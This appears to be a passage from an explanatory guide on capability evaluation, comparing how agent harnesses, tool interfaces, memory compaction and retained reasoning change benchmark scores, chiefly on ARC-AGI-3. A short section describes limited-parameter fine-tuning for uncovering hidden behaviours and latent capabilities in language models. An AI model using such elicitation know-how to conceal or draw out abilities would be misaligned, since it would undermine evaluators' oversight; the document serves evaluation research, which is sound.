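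*Simulate to Generalize* (2026) offers some evidence from longer tasks, in which agents used simulated apps to produce training data. Of the JSON runs that the paper's filters discarded, 25.76% had run out of steps, compared with 0.02% of the discarded Python runs. Each JSON step allowed only one call, while a single Python step could carry out a whole procedure. An agent working down a spreadsheet column one call at a time can run out of steps for the same reason.

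### Whether form alone matters

Code and JSON differ both in how the model writes a request and in what one request can do. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) points out that new tools for coding agents often change both at once, which makes it hard to tell why performance improved.

Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, separated the two by giving models the same functions in two forms. One followed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that presents each function as a named tool with a list of arguments. The other looked like a command line, with commands and flags. The harness translated requests in both forms into the same internal actions, then checked and carried them out the same way. The two forms differed only in how the functions were described, how requests were formatted and how feedback was worded.

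The study covered six models and 334 tasks in three text-based simulations: household chores in ALFWorld, online shopping in WebShop and school science experiments in ScienceWorld. Scores are out of 100, and each pair below gives the command line first and MCP second.

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 / 41.8 | 58.3 / 64.1 | 41.0 / 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 / 35.1 | 59.5 / 56.8 | 46.9 / 53.0 |
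| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 / 20.1 | 59.5 / 64.4 | 39.5 / 35.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 / 78.4 | 61.6 / 65.7 | 61.3 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 / 95.5 | 83.0 / 83.5 | 77.5 / 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.7 / 67.2 | 84.5 / 83.3 | 51.2 / 54.0 |

The command line scored higher in ten of the 18 comparisons and MCP in eight. In 15 of the 18, the two scores were within seven points, and many of those differences may be chance because each simulation had only 100 to 134 tasks. The largest difference, which is too big to be chance, was on household chores, where Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 with the command line and 20.1 with MCP. The same model did slightly better with MCP on shopping.

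That difference probably arose because the model chose different actions. Shi, Pang and Li report that on the shopping tasks, it clicked more and searched less when it had MCP. Badly written requests don't seem to explain the difference, because the same share of the model's attempts, 22.6%, failed with either form.

Sometimes the form of the interface causes an error directly. In one shopping task, a model using the command line searched for "men's dress shirts", and the apostrophe ended the quotation too early, so the harness rejected the command. The model removed the apostrophe and tried again but later ran out of steps, while the same model with MCP completed the task. A single case can't show that the apostrophe caused the failure.

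To reduce such errors, Shi, Pang and Li had the model choose an action first and then write the request. If the request failed, the model could correct the wording but not change the action. In their tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the score rose by 0.8 to 9.0 points in each of the six combinations of simulation and interface.

The study shows that form alone can matter, and that it would have been hard to predict which form would suit which model. A real command line might still be better than MCP, because the one in the study accepted only one listed command at a time. The model couldn't write scripts or combine commands, which is most of what makes a command line expressive. Four of the six models are also fairly small, so the effect on a frontier model could be smaller.

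Evaluators who compare interfaces also need to check that agents use the interface they are given. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared MCP with the command line in several existing harnesses on one software task. Agents that had MCP tools used them exclusively in only six of 21 runs.

### Interfaces that an agent builds

People have to read transcripts and write new commands to build an interface like SWE-agent's. In *Evolving Agent Interfaces*, Agashe, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this work with Agent S4, a system that develops a toolkit without changing the model that does the tasks or the harness around it. The toolkit is a folder of small programs and notes on when to use them. The model was Qwen3.8-27B, which is open and small enough to run cheaply.

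The process starts from a toolkit with 15 basic functions, such as taking a screenshot, listing browser tabs and extracting the text of an Office file. It then repeats four steps:

1. The system picks one or two existing toolkits as parents. For each parent, it draws two toolkits at random and keeps the one with the higher score on a set of validation tasks.
2. A second copy of Qwen, the builder, reads transcripts of an agent using the parents on training tasks. It looks for wasted effort and missing functions, then revises one parent or combines two.
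3. The agent tries the new toolkit on 30 training tasks and 15 validation tasks.
4. The new toolkit joins the others, even if it did badly, because a later version may make use of part of it.

After the builder has made 30 new toolkits, the system selects the one with which the agent fully solved the most validation tasks. The builder has no access to the validation tasks or their scores. It also gets no success labels for the training tasks, so it has to infer from the transcripts whether the agent succeeded. Other models wrote the training tasks, and reviewing models checked that none overlapped with the benchmark.

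In one OSWorld V2 task, the agent must collect receipts and the matching card charges for an expense claim. An agent with a mouse and screenshots opened the emails one by one, clicked through five download warnings and twice opened an invoice before it had finished downloading. To find one charge, it scrolled eight times and clicked "Load more" four times. With the evolved toolkit, the agent had a function that sends requests from inside the logged-in browser tab and returns the data as text. It used this function to read the mailbox and look up the card charges, and it downloaded three files directly.

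With the selected toolkit, Qwen fully solved 21.3% of the tasks in OSWorld V2. The paper describes this as 3.8 times the score of the same model with fixed interfaces, but that baseline ran in a different harness and could use only mouse, keyboard and screenshots. The paper's other results show how much each change contributed to the gain.

| What Qwen3.8-27B was given | Tasks fully solved, of 108 | Average partial score |
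|---|---|---|
| Mouse, keyboard and screenshots, in another harness | 6 (5.6%) | 20.7 |
| Python and shell commands, no toolkit | 17 (15.7%) | 44.9 |
| The same, with the starting toolkit | 21 (19.4%) | 44.9 |
| The same, with the selected evolved toolkit | 23 (21.3%) | 46.9 |
| The same, with a toolkit whose builder could test its code | 21 (19.4%) | 51.1 |

Moving to a harness that runs code accounted for 11 of the 17 extra tasks, the starting toolkit for four, and evolution for two. The final result is 3.8 times the result before the move, but about 1.35 times what the same harness achieves without a toolkit.

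A difference of two tasks could easily be chance. The 15 validation tasks are also among the 108, so the system chose its toolkit partly by using test results. In another run, the builder had a spare computer for trying out its code, and the best toolkit solved four validation tasks, compared with one for the starting toolkit. On all 108 tasks, both toolkits solved 21. That run's partial scores, which rose from 44.9 to 51.1, are better evidence that evolution helps.

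Agashe and colleagues repeated the process on ScienceBoard, which has 169 tasks in scientific programs. The mouse-and-keyboard agent solved 41.4%, the agent with code and the starting toolkit solved 55.0%, and the agent with an evolved toolkit solved 58.6%. Again, most of the improvement came before any evolution. This time the system sensibly retested the leading toolkits every few rounds. One toolkit that first solved 73% of the validation tasks averaged only 60% after a second test.

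The paper also reports that its small model beat GPT-5.5 (13.0%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (20.6%) at a few per cent of their cost or less. The lead over Opus is less than one task, and the costs exclude building the toolkit. More importantly, the two larger models worked through screenshots, without the harness that had nearly tripled Qwen's score. They may be able to score much higher with it.

For an evaluator, the strongest result is the increase from six tasks to 17, which required only a way to run code. Automated harness building is still worth watching because it could make searching through many harnesses much easier for evaluators and for people who want to misuse a model.

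### When extra tools get in the way

Adding a tool can also lower a score. For example, models stopped answering easy questions because the harness included an irrelevant function. In SWE-agent, the agent scored lower with a search tool that showed one match at a time than with no search commands. GPT-4 Turbo tended to step through every match until it used up its budget or context window.

Even an unused tool burdens the model, which has to read its description. Yang, Yu and Desell adopt a rule from earlier work that a tool is worth including only if what it adds outweighs the burden of having its description in the prompt. A tool that duplicates something the model can already do from the command line may well fail this test.

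Patel and colleagues measured the effect of a crowded function list by giving each model either the functions a question needed or 128 functions, most of them from unrelated subjects. With JSON calls, the longer list lowered average accuracy by only 2.3 points, which is less than one of the 31 questions. With code, accuracy rose by 5.5 points, but nearly all of the gain came from the three models with the line-break problem and two other GPT models, so it is poor evidence that a long list helps.

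The models did much worse when they had to find the functions in files instead of reading them in the prompt. With files, going from the short list to the long one lowered average accuracy by 32 points, and every model's score fell.

A large collection isn't always harmful, though. The toolkit that Agent S4 evolved for ScienceBoard grew from 15 functions to 64, and the agent had to look them up too. It still solved six more tasks than before and made slightly fewer model calls. The toolkit included a command that listed every function with a short description, and most of what the builder added during that run was for the scientific programs in the benchmark. An evaluator could try adding a similar index before removing tools from a harness.

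## Keeping what the model has worked out between steps

An agent with good tools can work for hundreds of steps, and every step adds text to its context. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a single coding-agent session routinely runs to millions of tokens, many times what fits in GPT-5's context window. The harness then has to select what stays in the model's context, and a poor selection can hide most of the model's capability.

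### Five policies for a long history

Suppose an agent is testing the security of a practice network. At step 3, a page shows a code that the agent will need at the end. At step 20, the agent works out in its private reasoning that one server rejects long file names. Some harnesses send only the visible replies back to the model at later steps. By step 100, the context window is nearly full.

| Policy | The code shown at step 3 | The rule worked out at step 20 |
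|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Available until the window is full | Lost, unless the harness keeps private reasoning too |
| Drop the oldest turns | Lost | Lost |
| Replace old turns with a summary | Available if the summary includes it | Available if the summary includes it |
| Invite the model to take notes | Available if the model wrote it down | Available if the model wrote it down |
| Send back earlier private reasoning | Available only if the reasoning mentions it | Available while that reasoning stays in the context |

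A harness can combine several of these policies. Keeping everything is the simplest policy and works well for short tasks. *MEMENTO* (2026) says that larger windows only postpone the problem, because models often do worse on long inputs.

Truncation drops the oldest turns, on the assumption that old information is the least useful. *Slipstream* (2026) calls this kind of assumption brittle, because a detail that seems incidental may turn out to be necessary much later. The code from step 3 is one such detail.

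Compaction replaces the history with a shorter version, which a language model often writes (*CompAct-Bench*, 2026). In *CompactionRL* (2026), the model continues from a summary plus the last few turns, so it keeps the latest state of the task word for word. *Slipstream* describes compaction as the dominant approach in recent agent frameworks, which usually trigger it well before the context window is full.

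Summarising at the wrong time can erase facts that the agent still needs. In an example from *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, a harness that summarised at fixed intervals did so in the middle of a web-research problem and erased four facts that the agent had already verified, so the agent had to guess. Waiting until the context window is full avoids some badly timed summaries but lets outdated and mistaken text build up. A summary may also turn a guess into an apparent fact, and *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that the agent can't detect such an error from the compacted context alone. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) tries to prevent this by checking the source of each entry and deleting those that come from neither the environment nor memory that has already passed the check.

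With notes, the model chooses what to keep, and it may not know at step 3 that it will need the code at step 100. If the notes are part of its ordinary replies, they also disappear when the harness drops those turns, unless the model keeps repeating them.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a demanding test of these policies because players must discover the rules themselves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. On each turn, the player sees the grid and takes one action, such as pressing one of up to five keys or selecting a cell. The player gets no instructions or stated goal. Games have at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules that the player should have learned earlier, so forgetting a rule makes those levels harder.

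The score rewards players for using few actions. Let h be the number of actions that a typical successful first-time human player takes on a level, and a the number that the agent takes. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scorer, gives the score for a completed level as

min(1.15, (h/a)²).

An agent that matches the human baseline gets 100% for the level, and one that takes twice as many actions gets 25%. Unfinished levels score zero. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has taken five times as many actions on a level as the human baseline.

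Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more, and the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. An agent that completes only the first three levels, at the human pace, scores 6/21, or about 29%. Extra credit for a very efficient level can make up for a slow one but can't raise the game's score above the weighted share of levels completed. The overall score is the average over all the games, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the agent finished 60% of the games.

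Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize calculates frontier models' official scores on a separate "semi-private" set of 55 games, which it shows to companies' models only through their APIs.

### GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning kept

In July 2026, OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on these games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to make sense of the game again on every turn.

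The harness also dropped the oldest turns once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells and each cell takes at least one character, so the model could see at most about 42 grids. By the end of a 200-action game, the model would no longer be able to see most of what had happened.

OpenAI then ran the model with its private reasoning retained and with compaction in place of truncation. These two changes raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model needed only a sixth as many output tokens. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. This is consistent with ARC Prize's description of the games as fully solvable by people, because a game could qualify if just two of its ten testers finished it.

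OpenAI says the model used fewer tokens because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before each action. This is plausible, but OpenAI published only the combined effect of the two settings, so its figures don't show how much each contributed.

Sol's official score of 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, so it shouldn't be compared with the 38.3% on the public games. The comparable baseline is 13.3%, its score on the public games under the official harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has the same problem, since it compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%. Scores can't easily be converted between the sets. The paper that introduced the benchmark describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the semi-private games as easier.

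### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. It sends the model's visible replies back to it, including whatever notes the model wrote in them. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these features preserve the private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compact long histories.

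"Reasoning effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies. ARC Prize reported these scores and total costs (rounded here to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
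| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than its best result with the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every setting. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort setting with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize runs each configuration once, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores may be due to chance.

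If setting the effort to none turned private reasoning off, the Provider Adapter had little or no reasoning to preserve. In that case, most of the 61.5-point difference in the bottom row would have to come from something else, such as compaction. The lack of private reasoning may also explain why, with the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. A model that can't reason privately may reason more in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. ARC Prize hasn't tested either explanation.

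Astra's notes were unusually compact. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record a sequence of moves for two coloured mechanisms. In another, it used a single line to record the turn number, its position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing. Even with such notes, it scored far lower than it did with the Provider Adapter.

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many people compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol. The mistake is easy to make because ARC Prize's *Results* list shows one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, with Astra's 99.95% and Sol's 7.78% in the same column. By November 2026, the list also had GPT-6.2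 at 100% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%. Scores that high leave almost no room for the benchmark to show whether a better memory policy would help.

### Facts the agent can look up again

Dropping old turns is harmless if the agent can get the information back. Lencevicius (2026) tested this in *When the Harness Decides Success*, using short artificial tasks in which the model learns a fact, carries out a series of routine steps and then picks the fact from ten options. The model could look the fact up again, by taking an extra step, in only half of the tasks. The routine steps were long enough that a harness keeping only the latest 24,000 tokens would drop the fact before the model needed it.

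GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost reasoning model, answered all 200 tasks of each type correctly when it had the full history. With the truncated history, it still answered all 200 correctly when it could look the fact up, and it almost always made exactly one lookup. When it couldn't look the fact up, it answered 15 out of 200 correctly, which is about what guessing would produce. Those failures are unsurprising because the harness had removed the answer. The useful finding is that truncation didn't reduce accuracy on the tasks where the model could look the fact up.

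Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from another company, scored 200, but 0 with the truncated history. It scored lower than Luna's 15 because it never guessed, choosing none of the ten options once the fact was gone. An evaluator who saw only those replies might think the model was unwilling to answer, when the harness had removed the fact it needed.

Coding agents can often reopen a file or rerun a test, which may be why truncation sometimes does them little harm. Lencevicius cites a study of coding agents by Fan and colleagues in which making dropped content recoverable did not improve accuracy. He also cites work by Mehta and Datta on simulated household chores, where simply dropping old content cut success from 56.7% to 22.0%. An agent playing ARC-AGI-3, however, usually has to experiment again to rediscover a forgotten rule, and every experiment counts against its score.

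Inviting Luna to take notes helped a little. When one extra sentence in the instructions asked it to repeat anything it wanted to carry forward, its success on the tasks without a lookup rose from 7.5% to 28.5%. Its weak point was deciding what to write down. Luna used the fact every time its notes still contained it, but the notes contained it in only 21.5% of the tasks.

When Lencevicius added summaries to the notes, Luna succeeded on 43% of the tasks where it had been shown the fact and 92% of those where it had worked the fact out from clues. The summaries or notes had kept most of the facts Luna worked out but lost most of those it had only seen. He treats this result as exploratory because he hadn't planned the comparison as a formal test. The result suggests that evaluators should check whether summaries preserve raw details such as codes and file names, even if they preserve conclusions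 well.

Truncation didn't save money either. Providers charge much less for the beginning of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text. Dropping the oldest turns changes the beginning, so the provider processes much of the prompt again at full price. With Luna, the truncated history used 10–16% fewer tokens than the full one but cost 2.9 to 4 times as much. The ratio depends on the provider's prices.

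### Which part of the harness helped

The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ in more than one way, so Lencevicius changed the parts one at a time. He ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public ARC-AGI-3 games with four versions of the harness. The first is close to the Standard harness, and the last is the Provider Adapter.

| What the harness did | FT09 | SB26 | R11L | CD82 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
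| Dropped old turns, invited notes | 18.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Summarised old turns, invited notes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 11.2 | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| Summarised old turns, no invitation | 18.1 | 100.0 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 36.3 |
| Summarised old turns, sent back private reasoning, no invitation | 100.0 | 100.0 | 14.3 | 73.0 | 71.8 |

The first and last rows differ by 62.6 points. Replacing truncation with summaries, while still inviting notes, recovered 86% of that gap without sending back any private reasoning. Removing the invitation cut the recovery to 43%, and adding the private reasoning then recovered the remaining 57%. The 86% and 57% add up to more than 100% because removing the invitation lost 43% of the gap.

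One possible explanation is that notes and private reasoning can each preserve the model's conclusions after the harness cuts the history, so losing one matters less when the other is present. Lencevicius didn't run a version with both notes and private reasoning, which would have helped to test this.

He says these percentages are uncertain. Each figure in the table comes from a single counted run, and two runs of FT09 with the first harness scored 58.2 and 18.1. The figure for FT09 without the invitation comes from a replacement run, which he did after seeing the original result and raising the limit on summary length. The original run scored 71.4. With that score, summaries alone would recover 65% of the gap and private reasoning only 35%.

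He also chose games on which the Provider Adapter was already known to do much better, so the percentages don't describe the benchmark as a whole. Time limits also affected the comparison, because two of the four runs with the first harness ended when they reached a 12-hour limit. Counting only the first 150 actions of every run reduces the gap to 54 points, which is still large.

Results for single games are in some ways more informative than the averages. On SB26, summaries alone raised the score from 5.4 to 100, so truncation was probably the main obstacle. On R11L, the model cleared only two of the six levels, whichever harness it used. Better memory made it more efficient on those two levels but didn't help it clear any more, so either the model lacked the ability or something else in the interface limited it.

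If forgetting is the problem, the harnesses should differ most late in a game. Lencevicius looked at ARC Prize's runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash on all 25 public games. On the first two levels, the model cleared 39 of the 47 levels it reached with the Standard harness and 47 of 50 with the Provider Adapter. From level four onwards, it cleared 15 of 26 with the Standard harness and 63 of 75 with the Provider Adapter. The wider gap in later levels fits the explanation, but it is weak evidence because each run stops at the first level it fails, so the figures mostly reflect how far the runs got.

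Compaction also introduced new failures. In three runs, the model used up the 8,192 tokens allowed for a summary on private reasoning and returned an empty one. A run ended after four empty summaries in a row. ARC Prize's harness later dropped the token limit because of the same fault. In the version with summaries and notes, 3.4% of replies in the five steps after a compaction contained no usable action, compared with 1.3% at other times, though there were only 22 such replies in all. Evaluators who turn compaction on should therefore read some of the summaries and the first few steps after them.

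## Telling the model's ability from the tool's work

ARC Prize has released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games without using a model, by replaying moves recorded from human players. So any gain from a richer interface may mean that the model could do more than a narrow test showed, or that the harness contains the solution.

If a harness gives a model access to a chess engine, the model will play superb chess by copying the engine's moves. A model that has only a code interpreter and writes its own chess program shows much more ability, although software picks the moves in both cases.

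### Checking where the solution came from

The simplest check is to run the tool without the model. The replay harness and the chess engine do just as well alone, so their results don't measure a model's ability. The tool's contribution is less obvious in other cases. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the winner of a 2025 preview competition, a small image-processing network that learned which actions changed the screen. The network scored 12.58% on hidden games with no language model, so a harness with a similar search routine could earn points without any help from its model. A Python interpreter scores zero alone, but the instructions that come with it may tell the model what to program.

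An evaluator can also put a weaker model in the same harness. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write a manual for each public game as it played, describing the rules and hazards it found. Other models then played the games with and without those manuals.

| Model | Without Sol's manuals | With Sol's manuals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.3 | 96.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 37.4 | 89.3 |
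| GLM-5.2 | 7.9 | 83.5 (unfinished) |

Sol scored 96.2 on its first run, when it had only the notes it wrote along the way. Without help from earlier runs, the four models scored between 8 and 96, so the harness alone can't explain Sol's score. With the manuals, the three weaker models came much closer to Sol. But the games test whether a player can discover the rules, and the manuals supply them. Gemini's 96.4 therefore shows that it can use a good description of the rules, which is a different ability from discovering them.

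Bedi argues that the manuals passed on understanding rather than stored solutions, because Gemini and GLM both got stuck on the game with the longest manual. That is some evidence that the manuals weren't complete lists of moves, but even a manual that lists no moves can contain most of what a model would otherwise have to discover. The results are also a software company's own, on public games.

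The manuals raised Gemini's score by 59 points and GLM's by 76. Sol scored between 94.8 and 100 in three later runs with its own manuals, so they added at most 4 points to its score. An evaluator therefore can't say how much of a score comes from a harness without naming the model.

Another check is to remove anything the designer wrote for the particular task. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the winning team in a competition for open-source entries gave a small Qwen model a live Python session and found that hand-crafted tools made it play worse. The third-place entry included a system for generating and choosing between candidate moves, but its best run had that system switched off. Both results make it harder to attribute the scores to the designers' additions, though neither comes from a controlled experiment.

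If removing the harness isn't practical, the evaluator can read it and list the information it gives the model about the task. Recorded moves give away the whole solution, and a rulebook gives away most of what a discovery test measures. General advice about what to look for gives away less, and a record of what the model has already seen adds no information from the designer.

### Opus 4.6 with a handcrafted harness

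The remaining check is to try tasks the designer never saw. Before launching ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games. It then ran these harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model run Python code over the history of its moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

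ARC Prize concluded that neither perception of the grid nor the API format was limiting frontier models, since a model with the right strategy could solve such games through the existing format. The TR87 result shows that the grid, sent as text, contained the information a player needed, but not that Opus could read the grid unaided, because the harness let it analyse past grids with code.

In a later prompt, the Duke team told the agent to parse the boards with code because reading them in full "can introduce precision errors". Part of the gain on TR87 may therefore have come from replacing the model's perception with a program. An evaluator could test this by giving the model a list of the objects on each board but no Python. Success on TR87 also does not show whether perception was the obstacle on BP35.

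ARC Prize also concluded that specially engineered harnesses are not a useful measure of general progress, because their gains on games the designers had seen don't carry over to unseen ones. The two examples support only the weaker claim that transfer was uneven. The researchers had worked on LS20, FT09 and VC33, so TR87 was an unseen game, and the harness worked extremely well on it. ARC Prize's paper reports only the two example games, so it's hard to judge how often the harness failed to transfer.

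Later results suggest that the failure on BP35 came more from the model than from the Duke harness. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives unverified scores for Opus 4.6 in a different harness, where one copy of the model delegates work to others. Opus scored 69.2% on TR87 and 0.2% on BP35, much the same pattern as before.

With Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, the Duke team's later harness averaged 97.4% over the 25 public games, counting the better of up to two runs on each. The maximum score per game is 100%, so the score on BP35 must have been at least 33%, even if the other 24 games were perfect. Fable 5 was released after the games became public, so they may have been in its training data.

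The replay harness supports ARC Prize's view better, because it shows that a score on the public games can come entirely from human knowledge. That argument applies to harnesses that contain knowledge of the games, but it is much weaker against one that only helps a model use what it has seen.

### A log with no answers in it

The Duke team's later harness, described in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is of this kind. It wrote every move and the resulting board to a file, which the agent could search with code. Everything in the file came from the game or from the agent.

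They compared this with the same coding agents without the log file. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, the log raised scores by 15.7 to 21.0 percentage points for three frontier models. Agents with and without the log received the same general advice, for example that a rise in the score means they have cleared a level. That advice may have raised both sets of scores, but it can't explain the difference between them.

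PRO-LONG's prompt is about 30 lines long. A rival harness has about 600 lines of instructions, which tell the agent to build and maintain a simulator of each game. With GPT-5.5, the rival scored 45.1% and PRO-LONG scored 41.2%. The comparison suggests that most of the score didn't depend on detailed instructions, though the harnesses differ in other ways and the rival's figure comes from one run per game.

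The Python interpreter raised GPT-5.5's score more than any other tool. The model scored 23.1% when it could only read the log, 27.2% when it could also search for text, and 38.3% when it could run Python. Tools for writing and editing files brought it to the full 41.2%.

The model still had to write the programs. In one game, the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 worked out the rules, turned them into a simulator and wrote a search program that found routes of more than 50 moves. Python ran the search, but the harness didn't specify what to search for. GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log.

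Fox and colleagues also tested the log on NetHack, a long dungeon game in which death ends the attempt. An agent made five attempts at the same dungeon and, in the log condition, could consult the log of its earlier attempts. The agents got some NetHack advice in both conditions. GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. Kimi K3, in a simpler harness, scored 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it. This suggests that harnesses developed on ARC-AGI-3 can also help in a very different game.

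ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG as well, and saw it write new tools for each game, including programs to parse the board and plan moves. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a maze solver, then a program for the combat rules and another for moving patrols. It also wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratchpad. That is fair, but Astra wrote the solvers itself, so they are also evidence of what it can do.

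Some harnesses start almost empty to make it easier to tell the model's ability from the tool's work. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one that begins with no stored memories, hand-crafted tools or game-specific instructions. The model then writes its own reusable skills and revises its prompt as it plays.

Companies that sell agent software have a reason to credit the harness. NVIDIA says its system raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and credits the system's design, not the model alone. Strands Agents reports 99.95% with the same model in a general-purpose harness. The 30% is Opus 5's official score on the semi-private games, so the companies may have tested on other games. If both companies' scores are accurate, their similarity suggests that neither design was essential, though the two may share features that were.

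### Should every model get the same interface?

ARC Prize argues that a common minimal interface makes comparisons between companies fair. In its original official tests, every model got the same short prompt and no added tools. People solve these games the first time they see them, without instructions, and ARC Prize thinks a general intelligence should also solve them without special help.

OpenAI argues that a test always measures a model together with its settings, so the settings should match those used in training and deployment. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier private reasoning, and its products keep that reasoning. OpenAI began its investigation after reading ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which drew on 160 replays. OpenAI's staff also saw a model that seemed confused, but traced much of the confusion to the harness. A replay alone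 may not show whether the model or the harness is at fault.

The dispute depends partly on whether using the same interface is fair to different models. If one company trains its models to rely on past reasoning and another trains its models to write good notes, a harness that discards the reasoning handicaps the first company's models more. But if each company chooses its own settings, a higher score may reflect better memory software or more effort spent trying settings. OpenAI's advice also favours OpenAI, because the company recommends its own settings even to people comparing models from different companies.

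ARC Prize says it tries to give humans and AI systems the same testing procedure, but this aim doesn't clearly favour its minimal interface. Human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next, which a model in the Standard harness can do only through its visible notes. Human players also can't run a search program. Equal treatment therefore seems to allow keeping a model's private reasoning between moves, but not giving it Python.

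In September 2026, ARC Prize decided to publish clearly labeled scores from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. This is a sensible settlement because each score measures something the other doesn't. Code execution is still off by default, so neither score covers the kind of system that Astra became in PRO-LONG.

### Evidence from training a few numbers

Fine-tuning is another way to investigate whether an ability was already in the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports experiments that trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters (the numbers in a model's weights). Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%.

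At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as a couple of sentences. That is hardly enough to store a complex skill, so the parameters probably gave access to something the model already had. The paper suggests that the number of parameters needed could help distinguish elicitation from teaching, since a skill the model lacks should take more parameters to add.

The figure of 50% is a best case, and a small change might also teach something simple, such as the required answer format. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* addresses a similar problem by adding control models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a random fraction p of the parameters and divides the resulting score by the score after training all of them:

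R = (score with fraction p trained) / (score with all parameters trained).

Suppose a model scores 40 after limited training and 80 after full training, so R is 0.5. If a similar model thought to lack the behaviour scores 8 and 80, its R is 0.1, and the difference suggests the first model already had some of the behaviour. If both models had an R of 0.5, the behaviour might just be easy to learn.

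This evidence shows that a large change in performance can require very little new information. That makes it more plausible that gains from a harness come from latent ability, but it doesn't show that any particular gain does.

### When the division of credit matters

To assess risk, an evaluator should measure the combined system that a relevant user could assemble, because a company whose network has been attacked has little reason to care whether the model or its debugger did the hardest part. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that Astra's 99.9% came from a model running in a harness, while OpenAI sells a model. But TNW also notes that the harness uses documented features that any developer can call, so a buyer could assemble much the same system.

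Running the tool without the model is still useful, because if a user could cause the same harm with the tool alone, the model adds little to the danger. With manuals written by a stronger model, the concern is that testing without them can understate what a weaker model can do. An evaluator who tested Gemini 3.7 Flash without Sol's manuals would have found a score of 37, although anyone with the manuals could get 96.

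A forecaster also needs to know where the gain came from. A manual for one game won't help with the next, while a searchable log may help with many tasks and become more useful as models improve. Developers may also build the best general ideas into the models. ARC Prize gives the example of chain-of-thought reasoning, which began as an outside technique for GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. A forecaster who credited that gain entirely to the harness would have underestimated what later models could do without one.

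## Measuring the gain from a richer interface

Two harnesses that score 30% and 38% on a benchmark may be equally good, because a model's success varies across runs and sets of tasks. A small test can also miss a real eight-point improvement. An evaluator who wants to know how much a richer interface adds has to plan the comparison before running it.

### Planning the comparison

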